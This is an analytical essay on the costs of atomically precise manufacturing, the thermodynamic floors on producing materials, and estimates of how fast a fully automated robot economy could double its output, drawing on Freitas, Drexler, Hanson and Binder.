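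The 10 cents for machine time depends mostly on an assumption about how manufacturers would behave. Freitas assumes that the machine sells for $4,400, although a similar machine could build it for about $10, because he expects manufacturers to block self-copying to keep it from ruining their market. If owners could copy their machines, machine time would cost a small fraction of a cent per kilogram. Drexler argues that equipment would stay affordable even at 1 percent of capacity, like a home washing machine, in a passage on Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, where readers post extracts from his 2013 book.

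Fast growth could make machine time much more expensive, however, unless the machines are cheap to copy. Freitas assumes 5 percent interest on the purchase price, which adds about 5 cents per kilogram of product. If the economy doubled every year, investors could earn a continuously compounded return of 69 percent a year by building more factories, and they would want as much from any other investment. Interest would then add 69 cents per kilogram for the $4,400 machine, but less than a fifth of a cent for one that cost $10.

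Factories this compact would take up little land and should produce little waste. Foresight Institute expects the only waste to be surplus atoms from a badly mixed feedstock, though any arsenic that goes in must also come out. Heat is harder to get rid of. Freitas estimates that about ten kilograms of working nanomachinery per person would give off as much extra heat as Earth could absorb without ecological damage.

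The remaining cost is design. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson expects fixed costs such as design, marketing and regulation to dominate once local factories are cheap enough to sit idle, as these costs already do for software and music. Recovering $500 million in chip design costs adds $5 to the price of each chip if 100 million are sold, but $5,000 if only 100,000 are. If AI systems do the designing, this cost falls too, except for the computing. The licence fee needn't fall, because it depends on who can legally stop others from copying the design. Hanson imagines companies charging most of a customer's income for bundles of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars.

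### The thermodynamic floor

The energy bill has a lower limit that no invention can remove. The thermodynamic floor is the least energy that physics allows for making a material from its natural feedstock. Chemists calculate it from the Gibbs free energy, *G*, which measures how much useful work a substance can supply at a fixed temperature and pressure. For *m* kilograms of product, the floor is

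*e* = (*G*out − *G*in) / *m*

where *G*in is for the feedstock and *G*out is for the product and anything that leaves with it.

The most common iron ore is an oxide, Fe₂O₃. Splitting one mole of it into iron and oxygen takes at least 742 kilojoules and yields about 112 grams of iron, so the minimum is 6.6 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg) of iron. Aluminium binds oxygen more strongly and needs at least 29 MJ/kg.

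For most of 123 engineering materials, including metals, plastics and ceramics, the minimum energy needed for production is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The energy that industry actually uses, called embodied energy, is higher, but not by much for the big industrial metals.

| Material | Floor (MJ/kg) | Present processes (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6.6 | 13 |
| Polyethylene | 17.5 | 28 |
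| Aluminium | 29 | 76 |
| Copper | below zero | 37 |

Best-practice iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires heat-recovery equipment, which itself takes energy and money to build.

A low floor doesn't guarantee a cheap metal. Copper is one of 11 materials, out of 123, with floors below zero, because their feedstock gives off more energy than the chemistry needs. Copper ore contains sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the copper absorbs. But miners have to dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, which accounts for much of the gap. Better technology could save a lot here, but it isn't clear that a machine that positions atoms would be suited to crushing rock.

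Atomic precision can't lower any of these floors. They depend only on the substances at the start and the end, so an arm that places iron atoms one by one needs at least as much energy as an ideal blast furnace. In practice it would probably need more. Suppose each bonding step may run backwards only once in a trillion times, to match Drexler's target for errors. At room temperature the step must then use up at least

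*kT* ln(10¹²) ≈ 0.7 electronvolts

of free energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. One such step for every carbon atom comes to about 6 MJ/kg. Drexler and Pamlin say that reliable operation requires several strongly exothermic steps, meaning steps that give off a lot of heat. In designing an early assembler, Freitas and Merkle assumed that it would lose one bond's worth of energy for each bond it made, which works out at about 56 MJ per kilogram of diamond. They took this as a minimum and described their assembler's overall efficiency as very low. If it wasted 99.9 percent of its energy supply, the electricity alone would cost more than $1,000 a kilogram, however perfect the product.

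The choice of feedstock affects the energy needed more than precision does. Diamond and coal are both mostly carbon, so turning one into the other takes very little energy in principle, whereas extracting carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 MJ/kg. Scrap metal has already lost its oxygen and mainly needs melting. Freitas suggests building goods from standard microscopic blocks that a machine could take apart and reuse, which would recover most of the energy. This would help a society replace its possessions, but adding to them would still require making new material.

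### What a kilogram would cost

At 20 MJ/kg, a typical figure for the energy in a bulk material, producing a kilogram takes 5.6 kilowatt-hours. American factories pay roughly 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the energy costs about 50 cents. The table compares this cost with approximate 2026 prices and two estimates for APM products. It assumes a $50,000 car that weighs 1,900 kilograms and a $400 desktop processor that weighs 50 grams.

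| Product | Price per kg | Multiple of the 50-cent energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | $0.80 | 1.6 |
| New car | $26 | 50 |
| Desktop processor | $8,000 | 16,000 |
| APM goods, Freitas | $1 | 2 |
| APM goods, Drexler's 2013 book | about $2 | 4 |

The price of steel has almost no room to fall. Most steelmakers burn coal, which is cheaper than electricity, so energy makes up less of the price than the table implies. A processor, by contrast, is mostly cheap atoms that are expensive to arrange. Making one now takes far more than 20 MJ/kg, but thermodynamics doesn't require that much.

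Drexler's estimates have varied. The 1991 text from the Foresight Institute puts energy at about a dollar a kilogram and raw materials at tens of cents. His later conference abstract, also from Foresight, gives tens of cents for the whole product. Freitas and Merkle cite *Nanosystems* for the view that materials would dominate the cost, at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram, before development, distribution and legal charges. The lower totals are consistent with the higher energy cost only if the feedstock supplies most of the energy or electricity becomes much cheaper.

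The 20-cent figure in *Radical Abundance* is for an "effective" kilogram, meaning the amount of product that does the job of a kilogram of today's materials. Drexler expects products to weigh a tenth as much, so he counts raw materials that cost up to a dollar a kilogram as 10 cents. Energy makes up roughly the other 10 cents. An actual kilogram would therefore cost about $2, more than twice the price of steel. This agrees with *Nano-solutions*, where Drexler and Pamlin estimate that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would cut the costs of labour, land and machinery more than a hundredfold and materials more than tenfold, but leave energy costs about the same. They assume that lighter products would make up for a process that uses more energy per kilogram.

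Most of the saving on structural goods therefore comes from using less material. Freitas supposes that a two-tonne car would weigh 200 kilograms if made of diamond-like materials, and Drexler, in his abstract, puts aerospace structures at a fiftieth of their present mass. Such reductions seem reasonable where the material is there for strength. They don't apply to food, and a very light house might need water or stone as ballast against the wind. Freitas calls thousandfold reductions, such as a ten-gram bicycle, somewhat speculative.

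Better performance can matter more than lower weight. In his abstract from the 1990s, Drexler wrote that chips then used about 10¹¹ atoms per device, counting only part of the silicon beneath, and that atomically precise ones could use about a hundred. Chip makers have since closed some of the gap, but the potential gain is still enormous. In an excerpt from *Radical Abundance* in the Foresight Institute's *What sort of abundance will nanotechnology bring*, Drexler writes of performance improving by factors from ten to over a million. If a kilogram of processors did a million times as much work, few buyers would care whether it cost one dollar or fifty.

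Aluminium cost $16 a pound in 1884, and the builders of the Washington Monument treated it as a precious metal when they used it for the tip. Two years later chemists discovered a cheap electrical process for making it. Freitas reports that the price had dropped to 19 cents by 1914, and that the cost of electricity kept it from falling further. Chips now have roughly as much room to get cheaper as aluminium had in 1884, but steel has little left because its price is already close to the cost of inputs such as energy.

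The floor is an amount of energy, though, and energy can get cheaper. Freitas considers covering an acre of vacant land with thin solar film. The film and land together would cost about $3,200 over ten years and supply 4.4 million kilowatt-hours, at less than a tenth of a cent each, before storage and transmission. At that price, our 20 MJ would cost less than half a cent. He predicts that landowners would raise their prices until most of the saving disappeared. This might happen at first, but at his output per acre, about 1 percent of the world's land could supply all the energy people use today, so competition should eventually bring down the price of power.

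### Abundance in a solved world

If Freitas's machines worked and every household of four ran one at full output, each person would receive 1,100 kilograms of new goods a year. Making that much for everyone alive, at 56 MJ/kg, would take about 16 terawatts, slightly less than the 18 terawatts the world uses now. That is a huge increase but clearly possible, so thermodynamics does not rule out plenty of ordinary goods for everyone.

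Bostrom (2024) goes much further in *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a "solved world" in which superintelligent AI has gone well, human effort serves no practical purpose and people can redesign their own nature, and he asks what would then give life meaning. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) distinguishes a society without work from one without scarcity, and both from a "post-instrumental" one, where AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including improving that person.

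These conditions require different technologies. Robots and AI are enough to end the need for work. Ending ordinary material scarcity also takes cheap energy and a wide range of products. Bostrom's post-instrumental examples require much more precision. Hammerton mentions tiny robots that exercise people's muscles while they sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that replaces study. A society could have plenty of houses and cars without having either of these technologies.

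*Book Review*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the premise with nanobots "too cheap to meter" that build a five-hundred-storey palace on request. If the palace weighs a million tonnes, about twice as much as the Burj Khalifa, and takes 20 MJ/kg to build, the energy would cost $500 million at today's price. Building one for every living person would take as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in thirty years. If the palaces were fifty times lighter, this would fall to about seven months, not counting servants or second palaces. Simulated palaces would need far less energy, which may be why the reviewer also suggests moving everyone into a virtual universe.

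Land is scarce in a different way, since people want particular places and manufacturing can't create more land there. Freitas expects cheaper construction to push up land prices in desirable locations, because more people could afford to build there.

Other goods are scarce by definition. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel names positional goods, such as coming first in a contest, and control over other people. Bostrom discusses both, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underrates them. In the blog review's example, athletes compete in robot bodies and the richest entrant wins by buying the best one, so wealth still matters however cheap robots become. Similarly, an AI companion could listen all day, but someone who wants a particular human being's attention must compete for that person's waking hours.

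Schwitzgebel also argues that abundance may not last. If some beings copy themselves and pass on the traits that helped them do it, the most prolific lineages will grow exponentially until they run out of resources. Settling space would only postpone this. A civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light occupies eight times the volume each time its radius doubles, while a population that doubles every century multiplies by about 10³⁰ in ten thousand years. The argument depends on nobody limiting reproduction, and Schwitzgebel accepts that some futures may avoid the competition, though he guesses they would be unstable. Even if he is right, a long period of abundance could come first.

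In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Hanson agrees that marginal costs would usually be close to the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials, but he rejects the idea that people would then feel they had "enough" and lose interest in competing. Drexler replied that he had never claimed this. Hanson expects people with less energy, fewer materials or worse designs to feel poor by comparison and work hard to catch up.

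### Free labour with ordinary factories

Many of the benefits that people attribute to near-perfect factories would come from free labour instead. Freitas's own figures show this. He expects his machines to make durable goods a hundred times cheaper and other goods five times cheaper. In 2005, durables took 12.8 percent of American consumer spending, other goods 29 percent and services 58.2 percent. If services stayed at the same price, the old basket of purchases would cost

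0.128/100 + 0.290/5 + 0.582 ≈ 0.64

of what it did before. Consumers could buy about 56 percent more of everything, which is a large gain but much less than radical abundance. Freitas adds that if robots provided the services too, their cost would fall as far as that of durable goods.

In the email discussion *Social Implications of Nanotech*, Hanson put manufacturing at only about 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods, with physical capital making up about a third of that. In another message, *Re: Nanotech* (2000), he estimated that the physical capital used in manufacturing earned 3.5 percent of American income and that all non-human capital earned about 30 percent, which leaves about 70 percent for people. By this accounting, free labour would affect about twenty times as much income as free factory equipment would.

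However, shares of current spending can be misleading. Aluminium was a negligible part of the economy in 1884, so the same reasoning would have valued cheap aluminium at almost nothing, but it later made all-metal airliners practical. Atomic precision might also be most valuable in products that nobody can buy yet, which Hanson's percentages can't measure.

The comparison is more reliable for familiar products. A car might contain 1,200 kilograms of steel, 250 of aluminium and 450 of other materials that take 30 MJ/kg to produce. Producing all these materials with present processes takes about 48 gigajoules, which would cost $1,200 as electricity. Doubling that to allow for ore, shaping, assembly and transport gives $2,400. If robots did all the work, from the mine to the showroom, and also built the machinery, the car's price could in principle approach $2,400 plus profits, taxes and interest.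 Freitas's 200-kilogram car would cost $200 to $400 at the APM estimates above. On a $50,000 car, free labour would save up to $47,600, and atomic precision about $2,000 more.

Much of what people mean by abundance would not require near-perfect manufacturing. With robots and ordinary factories, houses could be cheap apart from the land, and so could furniture, appliances and most food. Nursing, teaching and cooking hardly depend on how factories work. Without near-perfect manufacturing, though, goods would still come from large specialised plants and have to be transported, and builders would still need copper and other metals that carbon-based designs might otherwise replace.

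Ordinary factories could not make aircraft that weigh a fiftieth as much as today's, robots that repair tissue from inside the body, or a household machine that makes nearly anything. Computers would be an intermediate case. Robots could build and staff chip factories, which should make chips much cheaper. But the factories would still need some of the most complicated tools in industry, and each chip would still use far more atoms than the physics of computing seems to require.

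## How fast an automated economy could grow

Free labour would affect growth even more than prices. One reason today's economy takes decades to double is that nobody can manufacture workers. A company that buys a second set of machines also needs a second set of people to run them. If machines did all the work, including making more machines, that limit would disappear and physical production could grow faster and faster, which forecasters call an industrial explosion. Most of the speed-up would come from automation and lighter equipment, and atomic precision would add fairly little.

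### Robots that build robots

Forethought gets its tenfold gain from AI-directed human workers by multiplying three rough estimates. Constant coaching by AI might double each worker's productivity, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. Forethought rounds the product, twelve, to ten and expects the gain to take only a few years.

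The tripling looks too high. It is the gap between top firms and average ones, and some of that gap comes from things coaching can't copy, such as a good location. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses a much smaller number in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on automated growth. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only a third of the spread to management, research, computing and workers' education, the factors that AI could supply. That leaves a gain of less than 20 percent. (He counts output per unit of all inputs, machines included, so part of the disagreement may be about what to measure.)

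Robots matter more, because people can build more of them. One of Forethought's two estimates of how long the first robot doublings would take compares manufacturers' annual output with their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so if they had made nothing but more factories, they could have doubled that capital in about two years. This ignores wages, but Forethought thinks that running day and night would make up for them, and that superhuman management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. That shortens the estimate to about a year or less.

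The other method starts from a single humanoid robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average pace does $240,000 worth of work a year, and if it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a brief use of an existing factory, and a growing number of robots would soon need new ones. If manufacturers now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, a robot population that doubles every year would have to recover it in one, which makes the factory's share of the price ten times larger. Building factories in weeks would also cost more. Forethought raises its estimate to one or two years for these reasons, then roughly halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

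Forethought puts less weight on this second method, and an appendix gives "a few years" where the main text gives about one. The slower figure has some precedent, since production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled roughly every two years with human workers and ordinary factories.

### Flies, rats and algae

Forethought uses biology to estimate the speed of its final stage. Since bacteria may be too simple a model, it considers animals with brains that reproduce quickly. A fruit fly becomes an adult in a week and can lay up to a hundred eggs a day, so a population doubles in days under ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast the number of robots could double.

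This analogy is flawed because the animals' food supplies them with ready-made components. A fly larva gets the proteins, fats and sugars it needs from yeast and rotting fruit, much as a robot factory might receive crates of motors and chips. A comparison with a self-sufficient industry would have to include the years it takes to grow the orchard that produces the fruit.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it takes in |
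|---|---|---|
| Fast bacteria | Under an hour | Sugars and other nutrients |
| Fastest algae | A couple of hours | Light, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals |
| Fruit fly | Days | Yeast, fruit |
| Rat | About six weeks | Grain, protein, almost anything edible |

Algae are a better precedent than flies because they collect their own energy, build themselves from simple ingredients, and multiply faster than any fly. But like other living cells, they make too narrow a range of products to show that an industry could copy itself as fast.

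Designed machines might also copy themselves faster than any animal does. Evolution selects for survival as well as fast reproduction, and engineers have outdone it before, as with aircraft that fly faster than birds. Biology therefore sets no firm upper or lower limit on how fast machines could copy themselves.

The analogy also provides little evidence about precision. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an announcement for a podcast, calls the last stage atomically precise manufacturing, but Forethought argues that it would be fast because small things are quicker to build. Machines can be small without being atomically precise. An engineer who commented on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that an economy of ordinary machine tools at a fifth of normal size would double in about five weeks. Most industrial processes run about five times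 faster at that scale because everything has a fifth as far to travel, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small machines could keep copying themselves while a few worked on full-sized goods.

Forethought also estimates the final speed from experience in other industries. In many of them, costs halve after every one to ten doublings of production, and Forethought guesses that the growth rate of robots will double after every one to five doublings in their number. It extrapolates this from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots today to 100 trillion, the most that a twentieth of Earth's sunlight could power. The doubling time falls from a year to a few days on the cautious assumption of five doublings, a few hours on the middle assumption, and less than a second on the aggressive assumption of one. No factory could build a robot in under a second, so the trend must break down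 at some point, but the extrapolation doesn't show where. Forethought notes that it also leaves out the factories and infrastructure the robots would need.

### What industries need from one another

Binder's method relies on much better data. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables to track what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). The American government still compiles such tables, which show how many cents' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium, and so on for about 400 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how quickly these wear out.

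In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the workers from the 2017 tables and adds two industries, robots and computing. Every other industry buys enough of both to replace its workers. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of more than a hundred people, and that no other technology changes. He then sets household consumption to zero, so that all output goes back into production, and looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. The growth rate of that mix is called the von Neumann growth rate, because von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

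In symbols, the fastest-growing mix satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of each industry, *A* holds the materials and services used up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, *K* the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes goes to one of those three uses.

With only one industry the sum is easy. Suppose that it uses up 50 cents of its own product for each dollar it makes, spends another 10 cents replacing worn-out machines, and needs 50 cents' worth of machines to make a dollar's worth a year. It has 40 cents left to invest, so it grows at 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 a year and doubles in about ten months. (These numbers are invented, but they come out close to the real answer.)

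With plants running round the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling every ten and a half months. At present working hours, doubling would take about fourteen months. The growth rate is not very sensitive to the cost of robots. Free labour would only raise it to 0.85, and if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the economy would still double in a year and a half. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

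In such an economy, machinery would grow from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, construction from 5 percent to nearly 20, and metals' share would increase more than tenfold. The weakest part of the calculation is Binder's assumption that a machinery industry sixteen times its present relative size would use the same mix of inputs for each dollar of output. Leontief, by contrast, was projecting only five years ahead, for an economy that still resembled the one in his tables. The tables also average over whole industries, so a broad category could look easy to expand even if it includes a specialised machine that is scarce.

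Still, the two Forethought estimates and this one are all about a year, and all three assume factories like today's. None requires atomic precision, or any new science beyond whatever it takes to automate the workers.

### Depletion, delays and dinner

A real economy would grow more slowly than that, because rapid growth forces miners into poorer deposits, new plants take time to build, and people want to consume some of what they produce. Binder introduces these constraints one after another to work out how much slower growth would be.

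| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much mining equipment per tonne | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

Metals are only a small part of the depletion problem. Over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron about 50% more. Together, these increases would reduce growth by about 0.02 a year. Oil is a harder problem, because building four times as much capital as exists now would use up most of the oil in the ground. Coal would last, but using it would severely damage the climate.

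An economy that ran entirely on electricity would grow at 0.50 a year with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, before any delays or consumption, which means doubling about every year and a half. The solar figure is generous, because four hours of storage won't last through a night. Binder's table accounts for the change in energy supply by doubling the mining equipment, which reduces growth much less than his own electric scenarios do. If the robot economy stops burning fossil fuels, the doubling times in the later rows should probably be at least half a year longer.

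He assumes that equipment takes a month on average to become useful and buildings take six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so six months is fast but has been done. If buildings instead take two years and equipment takes six months, growth drops from 0.79 to 0.46, which is still far above anything in history.

Consumption makes the largest difference. Economists often model the choice between consuming now and growing faster with a rule that gives

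*g* = (*λ* − *ρ*)/*η*

where *λ* is the fastest possible growth rate, *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, and *η* how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Studies put *η* between about 1 and 2, so if people discount the future only slightly, they reinvest between half and nearly all of their output. Binder doubts that a model of one patient planner describes what rival firms and countries would do. If one of two equal countries reinvests everything at 0.8 a year and the other half, the first has more than twice the output after two years. He expects this to push savings up.

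### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy doesn't. America has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it is houses, shops and hospitals. Tearing those down for parts would save a few months at most.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry, without letting anyone's living standards fall. Binder uses energy production to represent the size of the economy, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply. Machinery and metals double within months of full automation because so little of the present economy makes them. Energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again, if people save half their income and new plants take six months to become useful. With 30 percent savings and a one-year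 delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

The size of the starting investment matters little. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13 percent of national income in an automated sector doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1 percent does so in about twelve. With a smaller investment, the automated sector has to double a few more times, but each doubling is quick at these growth rates.

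Under these assumptions, a forecast that the economy will double every year applies about five or ten years after full automation, not in the first year.

### Cheaper and shorter-lived machines

Present methods suit an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates, so a robot economy should be able to improve on them without inventing anything. Binder tries several changes in the third part of the series. Robots don't need offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. They also cost about 8 percent of what a human worker does, so it makes sense to use more labour and less machinery. A steel mill in the style of 1947, with a large crew and simple equipment, can then be a better investment than a modern one with few staff. (American industry has become steadily worse at copying itself. Over seventy years its von Neumann rate, with labour counted as free, fell by more than half, since firms spent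 that time replacing workers with machines.)

Long-lived equipment becomes a bad investment. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the life of a thirty-year machine, and the machine is a negligible part of the total for most of that time. Cheap equipment that lasts a few years is a better investment. With all of these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He thinks existing and historical methods can't support much faster growth.

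The main obstacle at this point is delay. Suppose that each machine can make *a* machines' worth of equipment a year, and that everything it makes takes *τ* years to enter service. Growth then satisfies

*g* = *a* e^(−*gτ*)

With *a* = 2 and a delay of three months, *g* is about 1.4 a year and the economy doubles in six months. If the machines become twenty times as productive, *g* rises only to about 7, and the economy doubles every five weeks. Making machines faster, even atomically precise ones, is of limited use if their products still spend three months in transit and on building sites.

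### The energy speed limit

Binder uses energy to estimate how far better technology could raise the growth rate. Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. A panel can't supply the energy for a second panel any sooner, so an economy that runs on such panels can grow at a rate of at most 0.1 a day. Its doubling time is at least 0.693 × 10, or about seven days, even if nothing else limits growth.

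Present solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because they have heavy glass and frames that must survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs one that only has to last a year. It is a plastic film that a machine unrolls over the ground and staples down, like the sheeting farmers use to keep weeds off. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

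The rest of the grid takes more energy to build than the film. Power has to be carried from sunny places to factories, and the factories have to run at night. Binder therefore adds 1,000 kilometres of aluminium cable on steel towers, and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. Cables, towers and voltage converters account for nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build the system, and the payback time rises to 10.4 days.

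He also has to count the smelters and factories that make all this. In a slowly growing economy their energy cost is negligible, because a smelter has decades to earn it back. In an economy that grows by a tenth each day, the average smelter is only ten days old. For growth at *g* per day, the payback time in days becomes

*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

and *g* can't exceed 1/*T*. Solving the two together gives growth of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. The time it takes to process materials and build the plants brings this to 16 days.

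Longer transport delays don't change the doubling time much. In four versions of the design, with and without storage and long cables, it stays between about ten days and a month even if every step in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport.

Several parts of this are optimistic. The batteries' catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Nobody makes the two-layer perovskite cells on anything like this scale. Binder used an AI model to estimate the lightest workable version of each factory. Most of these versions repay their energy one to three times as quickly as the corresponding industries do today, but the fleet of delivery vehicles does so nineteen times as quickly.

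The more serious limitation is that the 16-day bound applies only to the energy sector. In Binder's tables, making energy free shortens the doubling time of the present kind of economy only from seven months to five or six, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Those would also have to become much lighter and quicker to build. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains.

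### What atomic precision adds

Everything discussed so far uses materials made by processes that place atoms in bulk. Machines that placed atoms individually could speed up growth further, but they would still have to store and move power. A battery can't hold more energy than its chemical bonds allow, and a cable needs a certain thickness of metal to carry a given current. Binder therefore expects that a nanotechnology-based economy would still take weeks to double if it needs a national grid.

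An automated economy could grow somewhat faster if atomic precision cut the energy needed to make every material to the thermodynamic minimum. The payback time of the grid would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4, and if the factories' energy fell in the same proportion, the equation above would give a doubling about every six days, before accounting for delays. But products would be unlikely to reach that minimum, because precise placement also takes energy.

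The big improvement in growth rate comes from doing without a power grid. If tiny machines used power where they collected it, as algae do, the thickness of their solar collectors would limit how fast they could grow. Binder says that energy requirements alone can't then rule out doubling in several days. This claim is much weaker than his others, because he gives no design and no reason to think that such machines could build the rest of an economy.

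| Change | Doubling time afterwards | Needs atomic precision? |
|---|---|---|
| None (3.5 percent growth) | 20 years | No |
| Machines replace all workers | About a year | No |
| Industry adopts the cheapest existing and older methods | 4 to 8 months | No |
| Light, disposable equipment (shown for energy only) | About 16 days | No |
| Machines place atoms and never move power far | Perhaps several days | Probably |

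Automation shortens the economy's doubling time by about nineteen years, and lighter equipment cuts most of the remaining year. Atomic precision cuts perhaps twelve days more. The earlier steps have more time to cut, but atomic precision also contributes the least when measured by ratios. Automation speeds up growth about twentyfold, lighter equipment another twentyfold, and atomic precision about fourfold.

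That last factor could also come without near-perfect manufacturing. Small machines with short supply chains would be faster even if they didn't control individual atoms, and bacteria-like speed depends at least as much on closure and size as on precision.

### Eight doublings to the ceiling

Growth can't continue for long on Earth, though the last factor might matter a great deal if it could. The world uses about 18 terawatts. Covering all of its land with Binder's solar film would supply about 6,000 terawatts, about 333 times as much, or a little more than eight doublings.

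| Doubling time | Time from 18 to 6,000 terawatts |
|---|---|
| 4 days | About 5 weeks |
| 16 days | Just over 4 months |
| 6 months | About 4 years |
| 1 year | About 8 years |
| 26 months | About 18 years |
| 20 years | About 170 years |

A forecast of abundance or of a transformed world within a few decades of full automation therefore still holds in every row except the last. The speed of growth determines whether the change takes months or a decade or two.

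Accelerating growth saves less time than one might expect, because the slow doublings come first. Forethought's middle assumption for humanoid robots is that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. If the same were true of the whole economy and the first doubling took a year, eight doublings would take about four years, and the first three would take almost two and a half of those. The doubling time would be down to a couple of months by the time the land ran out.

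In practice, solar film would reach a limit well before it covered all the world's land. Generating a thousand terawatts would take a sixth of that land, an area about the size of North America. Materials would run short even sooner. The iodine and caesium needed for the perovskite would exceed known reserves at around 100 terawatts, and tin would run out near a thousand. Manufacturers could get more iodine from seawater and design cells without caesium. If precise machines could make good electronics mostly from carbon, the range of products they could make might help more here than their speed.

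Heat is a firmer limit. Dark film absorbs sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If land now reflects a quarter of the sunlight it receives and the film reflected a tenth, covering all land would add about 8 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, or roughly twice the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Fusion and fission would instead release new heat, about 12 watts per square metre at 6,000 terawatts. If people accepted no more than one watt per square metre, growth on fusion power would stop near 500 terawatts, fewer than five doublings from now. Further growth would require moving industry into space or shading the Earth.

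### Why economists expect much less

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted that, if AI advances extremely fast by 2030, the American economy would be growing by 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports some of the economists' reasons: no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, chips and energy are scarce, power plants and robot factories take years to build, and businesses are slow to adopt new tools.

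Part of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. In the survey's fast scenario, 55 percent of American adults are still in the labour force, so the respondents were not picturing machines that do all the work. Binder argues that a prediction of slow growth is really a prediction that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that it might not.

Another part of the gap comes from measurement, since Binder counts physical output and economists usually count GDP. GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it, so goods that become very cheap count for little. If the output of factory goods doubled every year but their share of spending shrank to 4 percent, and everything else stood still, GDP would grow by only about 4 percent. This can't explain the whole gap, because an economy that reinvests half of its output spends half of its income on machines and buildings,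 which would therefore weigh heavily in GDP too.

The most careful economic argument for slow growth is about bottlenecks. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a growth model from historical data on automation and found that automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly. They attribute the slowness to "weak links". When one task is a poor substitute for another, cheap and plentiful work on most tasks can't make up for slow work on the rest. For example, a house can't be finished until it is wired, however many robots are available to lay bricks.

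Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can move to the ones that remain. If one task in twenty still needs humans, everyone can work on it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. He thinks someone will probably have automated the rest by then. The arithmetic is right if people can learn the remaining work, which may be hard if it is surgery or repairing chip-making tools. His expectation that the rest will be automated in time is only a hope. But twentyfold growth is more than four of the eight doublings that Earth has room for, so it would transform the physical world even if the remaining tasks were never automated.

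Slow construction and slow adoption are weaker objections. The calculations above already include construction delays of months to years, and slow adoption would postpone the process by some years without changing how fast machines can copy themselves afterwards. The lack of a precedent is also unsurprising, since no past economy could manufacture its own workers.

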